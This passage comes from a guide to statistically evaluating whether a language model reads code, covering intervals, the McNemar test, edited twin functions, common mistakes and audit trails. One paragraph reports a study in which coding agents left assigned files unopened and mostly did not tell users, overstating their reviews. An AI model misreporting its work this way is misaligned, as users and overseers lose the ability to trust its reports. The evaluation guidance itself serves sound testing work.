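This method's intervals are slightly too narrow for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which 95% intervals of this type for a single model's score on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better. A Wilson-based interval for the team's difference runs from about 16 to 43 points, so the choice of method matters little here.

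The team could also use the McNemar test to calculate how often it would see such an uneven result if the edits made no difference to the model's success. The test uses only the 22 pairs in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that pairs with the same result on both sides carry no information about a difference.

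If the edits had no effect, each of the 22 pairs would be equally likely to favour the original or the twin, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models, counts the possible outcomes:

1. Twenty-two coin tosses can produce 2²², or 4,194,304, different sequences.
2. Of these, 254 contain two heads or fewer: 1 with none, 22 with one and 231 with two.
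3. Another 254 contain two tails or fewer, and the test includes them because a result this uneven in the other direction would be just as surprising.
4. The p-value is 508 ÷ 4,194,304, or about 0.0001.

A split as uneven as 20 to 2 would therefore happen by chance about once in 8,000 evaluations. This is not the probability that the team's conclusion is wrong. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, and it can't detect a faulty answer key or a badly chosen edit.

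Comparing two versions of the same function often narrows the interval, because an easy function tends to be easy in both, but here it makes almost no difference. With scores of 95% and 65%, the model would get about 37 functions right in both versions even if the two results were unrelated, and the team found 37. The pairs still show which functions to investigate.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that does these calculations from a table with one row per question. The library can also correct for multiple comparisons, which matters if the team tries several models or prompts, because each extra comparison makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. Chandrahas applied the correction to a published ranking of nine models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

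### Why a single demonstration cannot provide an estimate

The rate limiter demonstration was one success in one attempt. The usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that a model with no failures so far can never fail. Wilson's method gives 21% to 100%, and a more cautious exact method gives 2.5% to 100%. Even these intervals assume that the presenter picked the example at random, which presenters rarely do.

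A single edited example can't show a statistically significant difference either. If a model gets the original right and the twin wrong, the McNemar test gives a p-value of 1, because a single disagreement always favours one version or the other. Even if every disagreement goes the same way, it takes at least six to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One success can still be evidence that a model reads code if recall would probably have failed. But it doesn't show how often the model will be right about the company's functions, which is what the team needs to know.

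### What different patterns of results support

The team's result looks good for ordinary use, since the model correctly explained 95% of the original functions (Wilson interval 86% to 98%). But it correctly explained 65% of the twins (52% to 76%), which contradicts the part of the claim about unusual code. That part matters because people often ask for an explanation when code does something they didn't expect.

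The team checks the 20 answers that were right for the original and wrong for the twin. In 16 of them, the model gave the original's return value for the twin. It could not have memorised the originals, which were private, and it had not seen them in the same session. It probably filled in the rule that such code usually follows. An edit can also make code harder to follow, however, and the table gives a way to separate the two explanations:

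| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on originals and twins, low closed-book | The model reads code of this kind | The edits produced other familiar versions | Use less predictable rules |
| High on originals only, low closed-book | The model relies on what such code usually does | The twins are harder for any reader | Give the twins to programmers who don't know the code |
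| Low on both versions | The model can't explain this code | It didn't see all the relevant code, or the answer key is wrong | Put all the code in the prompt and have a programmer check the key |
| High closed-book | The model already knew the code or its documentation | The answers are easy to guess | Repeat the closed-book test without the project's name |

The team therefore gives the 20 twins that the model got wrong to a programmer who has never seen them. The programmer explains 18 correctly, so difficulty alone is unlikely to account for most of the model's failures.

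If the model has to find the code itself, a low score on both versions may mean that it didn't open the relevant files, not that it reads code poorly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the assigned files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user. When a report overstated what the agent had read, it missed planted defects almost twice as often as when the agent had opened every file.

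A model with a high closed-book score may still be able to read the code. Zhang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that a question may be contaminated, but the models they tested still did much better when given the code.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

The most serious mistake is to choose the examples after seeing the answers. A model that explains only 30% of a company's functions correctly has a 97% chance of getting at least one right in ten attempts, and a presenter who shows only a correct explanation will make the model look reliable. A missing list of the examples chosen in advance, including the failures, is a warning sign.

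A prompt can also give away the answer. "Explain how this token bucket works" names the algorithm, so the model can repeat a standard account of it. If the score falls when you ask only what the function does, the original wording was raising it. Running the closed-book control with exactly the same prompt should also reveal the problem.

Showing the model both versions in one session is another mistake. It may have affected the results if the model's second answer mentions "the earlier version", or if its score on the twins depends on whether they came first or second.

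Testers sometimes confuse difficulty with unfamiliarity. Suppose a model explains a 15-line textbook function correctly but fails on a 300-line function from a company's billing system. The billing function is less familiar but also 20 times as long. If programmers who know neither function do much worse on the longer one, the comparison can't show that the model relied on memory.

Old results can make current models look much worse than they are. GPT-5.2, for example, did far better than GPT-4 on the same edited programs. A slide that gives a percentage without the model's name and test date is a warning sign.

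Reusing published test items can make newer models look better than they are. A warning sign is that a model scores higher on the old items than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. The team should write new questions and twins each time it repeats the evaluation with later models.

### A checklist for someone watching a demonstration

An onlooker can learn a lot by asking a few questions:

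- Who chose this example, and how many others did they try?
- Has this code, or a description of it, ever been public?
- Which model is this, and could it search the web or run the code?
- Did it open every file that it claims to describe?
- Has anyone run the code to check the answer?

There are also three requests that take only a few minutes each:

1. Ask for the same explanation in a new session without the code. If the answer is about as good, the demonstration is weak evidence of reading.
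2. Pick another function from the same project, and ask what it returns for an input of your choice. Then have someone run it.
3. Change one line so that the program still runs but gives a different result. Ask for an explanation of the new version in another new session.

A presenter who hasn't prepared for these requests can't have selected the examples in advance. One success or failure doesn't prove that the model always or never reads code. But an explanation that stays the same after someone changes the program's behaviour is a good reason to ask for a larger test.

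### Publishing an audit trail

A score is easier to judge if its publisher explains how it was produced. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes that no leaderboard should publish scores without an audit trail. Ganhotra wants the same standard to apply to companies' internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on this test but did not describe the test's contents or how it had checked them.

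A small evaluation can supply most of what Ganhotra asks for. The parcel company's team could publish this:

| Item in the audit trail | What the team can report |
|---|---|
| Manual review and removals | Two programmers checked every prompt, rewrote four before the test and removed none |
| Hidden requirements | The complete grading rules, and confirmation that each prompt asks for everything the graders require |
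| Protection against leakage | The code was private, web search was off, and the closed-book score was 10% |
| Remaining uncertainty | A drop of 30 points, with an interval of 17 to 43, and the results for all 60 pairs |
| Score on a cleaner subset | Without the six functions it answered closed-book, the model scored 94% on the originals and 67% on the twins |

The cleaner subset contains 54 functions. The model correctly explained 51 of the originals and 36 of the twins, a drop of about 28 percentage points, so the six functions it could answer without the code don't explain the main result.

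The team should also record the details that *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) looked for: the exact benchmark, the software and settings used to run the model, the cost, and a breakdown of the failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 for disclosing these details, on a scale from 0 to 1, and none reported the cost of running the models. One person did the scoring, so the average is approximate.

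The team can't publish its private functions, so outsiders can't check the answer key. It could publish `storage_fee` and its twin as a sample and let an independent programmer inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Ghaderi cautions that full disclosure doesn't make a result trustworthy. Disclosure does let readers see, for example, that this evaluation used only one answer per question and tested no function longer than 80 lines.
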